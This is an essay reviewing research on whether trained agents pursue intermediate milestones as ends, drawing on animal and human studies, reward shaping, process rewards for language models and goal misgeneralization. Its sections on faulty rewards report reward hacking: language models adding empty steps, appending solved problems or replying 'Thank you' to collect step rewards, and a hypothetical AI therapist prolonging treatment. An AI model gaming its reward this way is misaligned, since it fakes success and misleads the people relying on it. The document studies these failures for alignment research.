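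Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's study and a 1937 study by John Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees respond to tokens much as they respond to the food the tokens stand for. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021), a study of free-ranging macaques that trade objects for food, gives the usual interpretation that a token has value only through its association with what the animal can get for it.

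Wolfe's result suggests that the chimpanzees wanted chips as a means, because they showed no interest in slugs, which were similar but bought nothing. However, this is not a full devaluation test, because the slugs had never bought grapes. To find out whether the chips had become ends, an experimenter would have to stop accepting chips that the animals had long been spending and see how long they kept working for them.

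Some animals hand over worthless objects. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, birds that had learned to trade tokens for food sometimes pushed other things through the wire mesh when they had no tokens, although this had never earned them any food. Ravens and capuchin monkeys have done the same, and some researchers think these animals enjoy exchanging for its own sake. The crow study favours the simpler explanation that the birds had associated handing something over with food. A bird without tokens also loses very little by offering another object.

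Animals that kept their money when they could have exchanged it for food would be better evidence, and Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, had some. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that earned food by dropping coins into a metal box. It had trouble letting go of even one coin. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The behaviour got worse over time, although rubbing the coins earned nothing.

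Their pigs had to carry wooden coins to a large piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward. The pigs did this quickly at first, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

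Breland and Breland explained this apparent miserliness by instinct. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may help to remove the shell of a crayfish, and pigs root for food. After long training, they argued, learned behaviour drifts towards whatever the species naturally does to get food. If the coins had simply become valuable in themselves, the pigs would have had no reason to root at them. Instinct also explains why hunger increased the behaviour, since a pig that wanted coins as an end should not want them more when it is hungry.

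The animals became so occupied with objects on the way to a reward that they delayed or missed the reward, which fits the claim that subgoals can displace the goals they serve. But the coins still led to food whenever the animals deposited them, so the attraction did not have to persist without that reward. The form of the attraction also came from instincts that a neural network does not have.

### Savers and overearners

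It is harder to test whether people want money for its own sake, because money almost never stops being useful. Someone who saves with no purchase in mind may be buying security. Suppose a worker who earns and spends $40,000 a year is considering putting $10,000 aside for next year, and that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, a common assumption in economics. Cutting this year's spending to $30,000 costs ln(40/30), or 0.29. If next year's income is certain to be $40,000 again, the savings will add only ln(50/40), or 0.22, so they are not worth the sacrifice. But if there is a one-in-five chance that income will drop to $10,000, the expected gain is

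0.2 × ln(20/10) + 0.8 × ln(50/40) ≈ 0.32

and the worker should save. An observer who saw the growing bank balance and no plans to spend it might wrongly conclude that the worker loved money.

Money can also bring status without being spent, and rich people who keep working may enjoy the work or the sense of winning. When a banknote is withdrawn from circulation, people exchange it for a new one. This shows that they did not want the paper itself, but it does not show whether they value wealth for its own sake, because a miser who did would also exchange the note.

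Christopher Hsee and colleagues ruled out most of these explanations in a laboratory experiment on what they called overearning, published in 2013. Participants could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They knew they could eat the chocolates only in the five minutes that followed and could not take any away. Those who got a chocolate for every 20 bursts of noise earned almost eleven on average and ate fewer than half of them.

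These people gave up something they liked for chocolates they had no use for, and they could not have been saving for an emergency. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people tend to work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, which they called mindless accumulation. That sounds more like a habit than a desire. Outside the laboratory, people can save surplus earnings, so a lifelong rule of earning while one can is usually sensible, and five minutes is a short time to unlearn it. The experiment also used chocolate, which people already want for itself, so it provides little evidence about how a means becomes an end.

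An earlier study by Hsee and colleagues (2003) used points, which are closer to money. Participants chose between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio, and most chose the short task. In another version, the short task earned 60 points and the longer one 100, and participants then exchanged 60 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. Many more people chose the longer task, although most still preferred vanilla. Hsee and colleagues called this medium maximization. The participants seem to have used points as a quick measure of which option was better. Hubinger and colleagues expect networks to store preferences for much the same purpose, because doing so saves computation. So a stand-in can influence choices even when people know exactly what they can exchange it for. However, the points were useless after the exchange, and nobody tested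 whether participants still wanted them.

### Money as a tool or a drug

If people do want money beyond its uses, the reason matters, because some explanations could apply to an AI and others could not. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) compares two explanations. On the tool theory, people want money for what they can get with it. The drug theory likens money to psychoactive drugs, which motivate people by imitating natural rewards, without the benefits to survival or reproduction for which the desire for those rewards evolved. Lea and Webley suggest that money might similarly exploit older instincts to trade and to play with objects.

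Lea and Webley argue that the tool theory cannot explain everything people do with money and that the drug theory explains the rest. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the distinction is too loose to reveal much about money, since even sex, food and drugs do not fall clearly on one side of it. It adds that problem gamblers literally resemble drug addicts, so no metaphor is needed. Lea and Webley's response, *Money* (2006), maintains that money is both a tool and a drug.

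If the tool theory fully explains the human attachment to money, money is not an example of a means becoming an end. If the drug theory is right, money is an example, but it depends on instincts that had already evolved, and a network trained from scratch in mazes has no instinct to trade. Language models learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they may pick up human attitudes to money, but those attitudes would come from the text and not from milestone rewards.

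Association would carry over most directly to trained agents, because reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever repeatedly precedes reward. But it has the least evidence as an explanation of the human attachment to money, since the animals that worked for tokens either ignored useless ones or behaved in ways that habit and instinct can explain.

### How anything could acquire a new final end

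*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) also describes a philosophical reason to doubt that a means could ever become an end, which it traces to Aristotle and Hume. To learn is to correct oneself against some standard. If an agent changes a goal because the goal has done badly by a further standard, the goal was only a means of meeting that standard. The standard was the agent's final goal, and the agent has not changed it. So it seems that no agent could learn a new final goal.

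Petersen reports that Bostrom applies this to reinforcement learning. The agent learns better and better estimates of what is useful for getting reward, while its final value remains the reward function. Petersen's own example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen more than its knights, but it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game.

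Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the reward function is the agent's own goal. If the training algorithm selects the agent's goals, as Ngo and colleagues hold, it can give the agent a new final end without the agent making any judgment. Petersen does not count every change of mind as learning. If cosmic rays rearranged someone's brain, that person might want new things without having learned to want them. Similarly, Gay's miser forgot the connection between money and what it buys but kept desiring money, without deciding that money was better. The puzzle therefore rules out reaching a new final end by reasoning, but an agent could still acquire one in another way.

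Petersen thinks that even reasoning can do more than the puzzle suggests, because many final ends are vague. He discusses Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who begins by hoarding wealth and ends by spreading good cheer. One could say that Scrooge exchanged one final end for another, or that he always wanted to be happy and changed his beliefs about what that involved. Petersen is willing to call both learning a final value, since in each Scrooge makes a vague goal more precise.

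On the second description, Scrooge wanted happiness and mistakenly thought it consisted of having money. Money was therefore never his terminal goal, and experience could correct his mistake. Similarly, an agent with a vague goal such as "do well in this maze" might think collecting keys is part of doing well, and revise that view after encountering some open doors.

Vague goals can also change for bad reasons. People who cannot reach some grapes may look for another way to get them, or may decide that they never wanted the grapes. Petersen calls the second response "thinkful wishing", the counterpart of wishful thinking, because it adjusts the wish to fit the facts. An agent that could revise its own goals might likewise settle for the key if it almost never reached the treasure, and sparse rewards would make this more likely. Basic reinforcement learning algorithms do not let the agent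 edit its goals in this way, so the possibility concerns more sophisticated systems.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A milestone reward resembles the pleasure of a sweet taste more than it resembles money. Money has no appeal to a newborn and gets its value from what it buys, like a key in a maze where only the treasure is rewarded. Sweetness is pleasant immediately, whether or not the body needs energy, and people enjoy even sweet drinks that contain none. A reward for picking up the key is just as direct. The taste for sweet food is therefore a better precedent than a miser's love of money for the claim that agents will pursue rewarded steps even when those steps are no longer useful. But people who drink diet soda still get the reward of a sweet taste, whereas a designer can stop rewarding an agent for picking up keys.

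Petersen draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. Separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for children have on average led enough people to reproduce, even though people often get the rewards without the result. He suggests giving a machine several simple rewards in the hope that they will blend into one richer goal. A machine meant to make paperclips could earn rewards for the sight of a pile of clips, the feel of the wire and the sound of clips landing. A photograph of paperclips would not satisfy all three. By the same reasoning, an agent rewarded for the key, the door and the treasure might come to want to get through the maze rather than any one of the three. Petersen warns that the blend may also miss what the designer intended, as it did with people, who mostly aim at something like happiness rather than at having as many descendants as possible.

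People's innate drives could make them either less or more likely than a network to value a subgoal for its own sake. A miser still gets hungry and cold, which reminds him what money is for. A network has no such reminder unless its training supplies one, so a subgoal could more easily replace the goal it was meant to serve. But if human greed depends on instincts that evolved for other purposes, as the drug theory holds, a network without those instincts would be less likely to develop something similar.

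Money can also be exchanged for almost anything, and no amount of it is obviously enough. Few milestones in training tasks are like this. A key, for example, opens one door, and a second key is usually useless. Taken at face value, then, the human case is a reason to worry about agents that come to value resources or computing power, but a much weaker reason to expect a lasting attachment to keys.

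Money also rarely stops buying what people want, so their attachment to it usually doesn't fade the way a dog's response to a bell does when food stops following. An agent that trains only with locked doors likewise always needs a key, but its designer can leave some doors unlocked.

People keep learning all their lives, but developers often fix a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before releasing it. Mill thought people could become more miserly over decades. A model with fixed weights cannot change in this way, and it cannot unlearn an attachment through experience either, although it may still detect within a single task that a key is useless.

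## Whether the reward itself makes it best to stay at the milestone

Like the bicycle that circled its starting point, an agent can get stuck simply because it receives more reward for staying than for going on. A very small fault in the reward can cause this, even when nobody has deliberately rewarded a milestone.

### A boat and a ladder

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as shaping rewards that changed the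 best policy because they were not potential-based. But these points were already part of the game, not added by the researchers, who had assumed that a high score would mean a fast race.

OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations or feedback might prevent such failures. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried both together on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agents never saw the game's score. They first imitated an expert player and then earned rewards from a reward model, a network that learns what to reward from a judge's choices between pairs of short clips.

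The researchers saw no lasting exploitation of the reward model while the judge kept comparing new clips during training. They then froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other games, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which the *Montezuma* agent climbs to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stays there. In *Private Eye*, another of these games, the agent paced back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

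### Paying for value as if it were reward

The top of the ladder has a high value, but the game gives no reward for reaching it. Marklund and colleagues show how much damage confusing the two can do, using a model with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, which takes it to the means.
- At the means, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
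- At the end, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. In each cycle, an agent that always tries to move spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over these 102 or so steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve.

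Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 at the means instead of −1. A full cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays at the means earns 1 per step. The best policy under this reward is to go to the means and stay there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average that any policy can have. The condition that Marklund and colleagues derive implies that any reward above about 0.2 at the means, only a hundredth of the reward at the end, has this effect.

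A designer could make the same mistake by blending value into the reward. Without discounting, the difference in value between two states is the extra reward an agent can expect in total from starting in one rather than the other. If the common state has a value of 0, the means has a value of 18.6 and the end 19.8. The means is worth almost as much as the end because an agent there is one step away from a reward of 20, while an agent in the common state faces a wait of about 100 steps. The blended reward is

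(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the share of value in the blend. With β at 0.1, the reward at the means becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or 0.96. The table gives the average reward per step for three policies.

| Policy | True reward | Reward of 1 at the means | Blend with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep cycling through the means and the end | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
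| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 1 | 0.96 |

In this example, staying becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 0.06. The threshold is generally close to 1/M + ε, so it shrinks as the end becomes more rewarding and harder to reach. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, a blend with just over 0.2% value is enough. Marklund and colleagues show in their first theorem that, for any positive share of value, however small, there are a large enough M and a small enough ε that any blend with at least that share makes it best to stay at the means forever.

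They identify two features of the model that make it so sensitive. The agent cannot visit the most rewarding state often, and it can stay indefinitely in a state with a high value but a low reward. Without the first feature, the mistake would be harmless. If every attempt to leave the common state succeeded, a cycle would take three steps and earn 21/3 = 7 per step even with the mistaken reward, so the agent would not stay at the means for 1 per step.

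The boat race has both features, because a boat can finish a race only once but can hit the targets again and again. *Montezuma's Revenge* also has both, because completing the level ends the game but the ladder is always available. A maze with a key has the second feature only if the agent can collect the key reward repeatedly.

The theorem covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a faulty reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

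### Rewards learned from people's choices

A designer who never adds a milestone reward can still end up with one, because reward models often learn from people's choices. In a common method, a person sees two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The method assumes that the person compares the total reward within each clip, and that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

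where R_A and R_B are those totals. It then looks for the rewards that best explain the choices.

But people also look ahead. If one clip shows an agent picking up a key and another shows it walking into a corner, a person may choose the first because the key leads to the treasure. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people add the value of a clip's last state to the rewards earned before it. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the reward in that state cancels out, and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the final states. Because the method does not account for people looking ahead, it treats this difference as a difference in reward.

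For example, one clip might show an agent moving from the means to the end, while the other shows an agent staying at the means. The true rewards of the two final states differ by 21, but their values differ by only about 1.2. A person who looks ahead would choose the first clip about 77% of the time. From enough such choices, the method would estimate that the end's reward is only about 1.2 higher than the means' reward.

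Marklund and colleagues' second theorem shows that this happens everywhere if the method has unlimited data of this kind and the comparisons link all the states. The learned reward is then the value function plus a constant. Their third theorem applies this to the three-state model. With ε at 0.01, the learned reward makes it best to stay at the means whenever M is greater than about 1.01, so the end only has to be worth slightly more than the reward lost in reaching it. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the same failure.

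These theorems describe an idealized judge, but experiments by Ibarz and colleagues provide some evidence from real ones. Their human judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The researchers had expected this preference to help in games that require a lot of exploration, but it instead produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

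The agent on the ladder is less clear evidence that the judge's foresight was the cause. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that compared clips by their true game score and ignored what might follow. If the frozen reward model came from one of those runs, foresight cannot explain the agent's behavior. The model may instead have learned that ladders tend to appear in clips where the player scores.

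Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model that learned from choices between therapy transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the AI might earn the most reward by keeping the patient practising for a minute at a time. A company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would also need correcting.

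### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Rewarding a language model for each step of its solution to a mathematics problem risks the same trap, because the model can add steps almost without limit but gives only one final answer. Developers often reward steps using a process reward model, a second network that scores each step, usually for whether it is correct or likely to lead to the right answer.

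Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and, in some runs, up to 1 for each step. The model's accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 24.9% to 30.6% when they rewarded only correct answers, but fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data when they rewarded the steps as well. The model had learned to add short, pointless steps, some only a word or an emoji. In one solution, a step containing only the word "ready" scored 0.12, so 42 such steps would earn as much as a correct answer.

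Later researchers found other versions of the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that failed a problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and received full reward for it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and deducts 0.3 from solutions that loop without reaching the exact answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reviews studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps, or used very few steps, without improving their answers.

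A model can also favour one kind of step over another. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that steps in which a model thought about its approach could score much higher than steps in which it tried to carry out the solution. When the model was trained on the sum of these scores, it learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

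Cheng and colleagues blamed the adding up of step scores, so they judged each solution by its worst step instead, which meant extra steps could not raise the reward. The average test score rose to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% they got by rewarding only correct answers. But around update 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model scored such replies highly because it reads from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. When they also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%.

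*VeriGate* (2026) likewise checks the final answer, because a process reward model is a learned approximation and can be biased. This helps when a program can check answers, but many tasks have no such program.

### Paying for progress

Another remedy is to reward the change in the chance of success rather than the chance itself. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) estimates this chance by having a second model, the prover, try to finish the solution from different points. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time from the question alone. If the model in training only restates the question, the prover's chance stays at 90%. Rewarding the chance itself would give this useless step 0.9, while rewarding the change would give it 0.

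When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success estimated with strong provers, the resulting models only rephrased the question. This closely matches the three-state model, since the chance of success is a value and the researchers used it as a reward. When they rewarded progress as well as correct answers, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with rewards for outcomes alone, and the model needed only about a fifth or a sixth as many training attempts. The choice of prover matters, because one that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails shows hardly any progress at any step.

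Gao and colleagues tried a related rule, in which each step earns its own score minus the score of the next step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before the final answer, they earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step, and further steps cannot increase it. Combined with a cap on high scores, this rule brought accuracy back to 31.4%, slightly better than rewarding only correct answers. The rule is not fully potential-based, because the model can still choose a first step that scores well, but it can gain at most 1 point this way, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

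*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the shaping theorem. Its potential is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the reasoning has not yet gone wrong. Each step then earns log(1 − h), where h is the estimated probability that the step is the first mistake. A step with no estimated risk of error earns 0, and one with a 10% risk earns about −0.11. Since no step earns a positive reward, repeating steps cannot increase the total.

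In their experiments, two more conventional step rewards led models to write long, repetitive solutions that earned more and more reward while accuracy fell. With the new reward, which did not involve checking any answers during training, the model scored 77.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76.2% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. But the theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for an existing reward, and here there was no separate reward for a correct answer. The total reward was the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution was correct. If that estimate is too high for some kind of wrong solution, the best policy may be to produce solutions of that kind.

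Errors in the estimates can matter even when the exact reward would leave the best policy unchanged. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bradley Knox and colleagues of one such reward, an action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. When the researchers used learned approximations of this reward, their agents performed poorly in several test environments.

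### The best policy and the agent's goal

When staying at a milestone is the best policy, an agent that stays there shows that the reward was badly set, but its behavior doesn't show what it wants. In the three-state model, a program with no goals could produce the worst outcome by following two instructions: leave the common state, and stay at the means.

Similarly, the boat agent might have wanted to hit targets or to score points, or it might only have learned how to steer in that lagoon. Any of these would have made it circle as long as the targets earned points. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to put the trained agent on a course where the lagoon looked different and the agent could see that the targets no longer scored.

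The same question applies to good behaviour, such as checking an answer. *PAPO* (2026) compared a model trained with step rewards to one rewarded only for outcomes. On problems that both solved, the step-rewarded model explicitly checked its answer 47.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-only model. Solutions with a check had earned higher step scores in training. The model may check to get answers right, or it may have come to check regardless of whether it helps. A devaluation test for this habit would use problems where checking has a downside and cannot change the answer.

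## Whether training lets an agent tell the means from the end

Even when its reward is correct, an agent can also learn to pursue a milestone instead of the final outcome if the two always occurred together in training. The main evidence comes from experiments published in 2022. Later work has measured how much variety in training prevents this mistake.

### Keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it touched, each key opened one chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

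The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. These detours earned it nothing and delayed its rewards. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys is less sparse than opening chests and was correlated with reward in training.

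With k keys and c chests within reach, the agent can open min(k, c) chests. The training mazes always had fewer keys than chests, so this number was k, and one more key would always have meant one more chest. A network that treats every key as worth a chest makes no mistake in such mazes, so training did not correct the agent. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the same network overvalues seven of the keys.

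Discounting does little to discourage detours, either. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour to a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by only about 2%, as long as the agent does not run out of time.

The agent may therefore have been collecting keys as a means and misjudged how many it needed. It had never been in a maze with more keys than it needed. Its attempts to reach the pictures look more like an attraction to keys themselves, but it may have failed to distinguish the display from the maze. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a similar confusion in an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When researchers made a villager stand still under some leaves, the agent mistook him for a tree and attacked him. It often killed him, but that does not show that it wanted to kill villagers.

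### Shields without monsters

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed an agent on a grid with apples, shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. It gets no points for picking up a shield, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

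The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained in short episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. The agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

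This comes close to a devaluation test, because without monsters the shields are worthless, the agent can see the whole grid, and collecting shields takes time it could spend collecting apples. The agents with short episodes still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the short episodes contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, because agents earned points for apples and never for shields. But this did not determine which goal the agents learned, since an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in 25 steps.

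### An unnecessary question and a bad guide

The same researchers found a similar mistake in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten example conversations in which a computer asks the user for the value of each letter in an expression such as j + o − 6, then evaluates the expression. Every example had exactly two letters. The model also did well on expressions with one or three letters. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

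Asking a question is useful only for learning a missing value, and the prompt's instructions were to answer once all the values were known. But the rule "ask something before answering" fitted all ten examples. The case shows how a model can misread a pattern in its prompt. It does not show what reinforcement learning does to a model, because no reward was involved and the model's weights did not change.

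Another of their examples does involve reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not design it to produce the mistake. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent for part of the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route, although following itself earned no reward.

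The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its observations included the rewards it had just received, so it could in principle have noticed the losses and left the partner. An agent that had learned to seek reward in general should have done so, but this one had apparently learned to follow its partner, because the partner had never been wrong in training.

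Language models can also pick up keys they don't need, even without any training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to navigate small grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

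On other grids, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference. Collecting the key added no steps, so this result shows at most a weak preference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a language model may already be attracted to some milestones before a designer has rewarded any.

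### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues concerns a place rather than a means. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably got its points by running into coins by accident.

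Unlike getting a key, reaching the end of a level in CoinRun was never a step towards a further reward. CoinRun therefore shows that an agent can confuse two things that always occur together, and the example with keys shows that this can also happen when one is a means to the other.

CoinRun also provides evidence about what can be learned from an agent's value function. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated the value of each state and was used to train the actor. The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference.

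The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, so an agent that pursued what its critic valued should have stopped there. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to keep moving right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. A critic's high value for a milestone is therefore weak evidence that the agent pursues it, even when the actor and critic come from the same training.

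*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test of whether an agent intends an outcome, based on how its behaviour changes when an experimenter intervenes. A CoinRun agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end of the level when the coin is placed right in front of it, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin. One could test the maze agent similarly by giving it enough keys for every chest at the start. If it still looked for more keys, it would not be doing so to open chests.

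*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead trains agents whose policies are decision trees that a person can read. In principle, a reader could see whether the rules refer to the goal or only to the corner where it usually was, but few of the networks that people worry about are so easy to read.

Langosco and colleagues compare how well pursuit of a goal and a set of fixed rules explain an agent's path. In a test on paths they had constructed themselves, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent pursuing a goal had produced the paths that always led to the goal's old location. But the fixed rules in the comparison could respond only to the type of square ahead. A more elaborate habit, such as walking to a remembered place from anywhere, could easily be mistaken for pursuit of a goal. Shah and colleagues avoid the issue by counting behaviour as goal misgeneralization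 whether or not the agent represents a goal internally.

### Which feature the agent learns

When several features occur together in training, it is hard to predict which one an agent will learn to pursue. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently following the colour rather than the shape.

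*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces apparent preferences for shape to the colour channel that an agent uses to detect its target. Which channel the agent uses may depend on the random numbers at the start of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of different colours and shapes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

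Their agents' choices were still largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object based on an agent's choices in some pairs of objects, then used the scores to predict its choices in other pairs. In about 90% of those other pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. So an agent may have fairly consistent preferences in situations where its training gave it no reason to prefer anything.

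### How much variety is enough

In most of these experiments, more varied training greatly reduced the mistake. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, their CoinRun agents became much more likely to go to the coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

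Other tasks needed more training examples that distinguish the means from the end. For *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built their own version of the keys-and-chests game. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests.

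They found a similar threshold when a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. When the cheese was usually on a dish, only about 1% of the mazes had to separate the cheese from the dish. The task with keys might have needed so many such examples partly because a detour for a useless key does the agent little harm. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the corner task needed about as many, and a mouse that goes to an empty corner may get no cheese at all.

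These results are encouraging for a designer who knows what to vary. A designer who suspects that an agent pursues keys for their own sake can add mazes with spare keys, but identifying every fact that was always true in training is much harder. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user's meetings, then keeps recommending restaurants during the pandemic, when the user would rather have a video call. Its designers would have had no obvious reason to include a pandemic in its training.

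More varied training may also teach an agent to seek reward, as some researchers expect, but the agents in these mazes could not represent a grader.

### Choosing levels by regret

A designer may not have to guess which situations to add. Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose mazes with spare keys make up 1% of training, and an agent that hoards keys loses half the possible reward in them. It loses only 0.5% of the possible reward on average, so the hoarding can persist if the designer stops training once the agent's average reward is within 1% of the best possible.

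Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and the designer accepts any policy whose average reward in training is within ε of the best possible. If the levels that distinguish the two goals make up at most a fraction ε of training, then some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal in new levels. They do not prove that training is likely to find such a policy.

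Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. For the hoarding agent, a program that looks for high regret would choose mazes with spare keys. The loss on the training levels then rises from 0.5% to 50%, so training pushes the agent strongly to change. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its reward is within ε of the best possible under any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that the program can produce the necessary levels and that the reward is correct in them.

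Practical methods only approximate this. Prioritized level replay samples levels at random and keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is highest. ACCEL also makes small changes to the levels it has kept. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, both methods prevented the mistake when 1% of the levels separated the goals, which was too few for ordinary training to prevent it.

ACCEL with the exact regret gave the best results. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But to calculate the exact regret for keys and chests, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting them in each maze, and few real tasks can be solved this way in advance.

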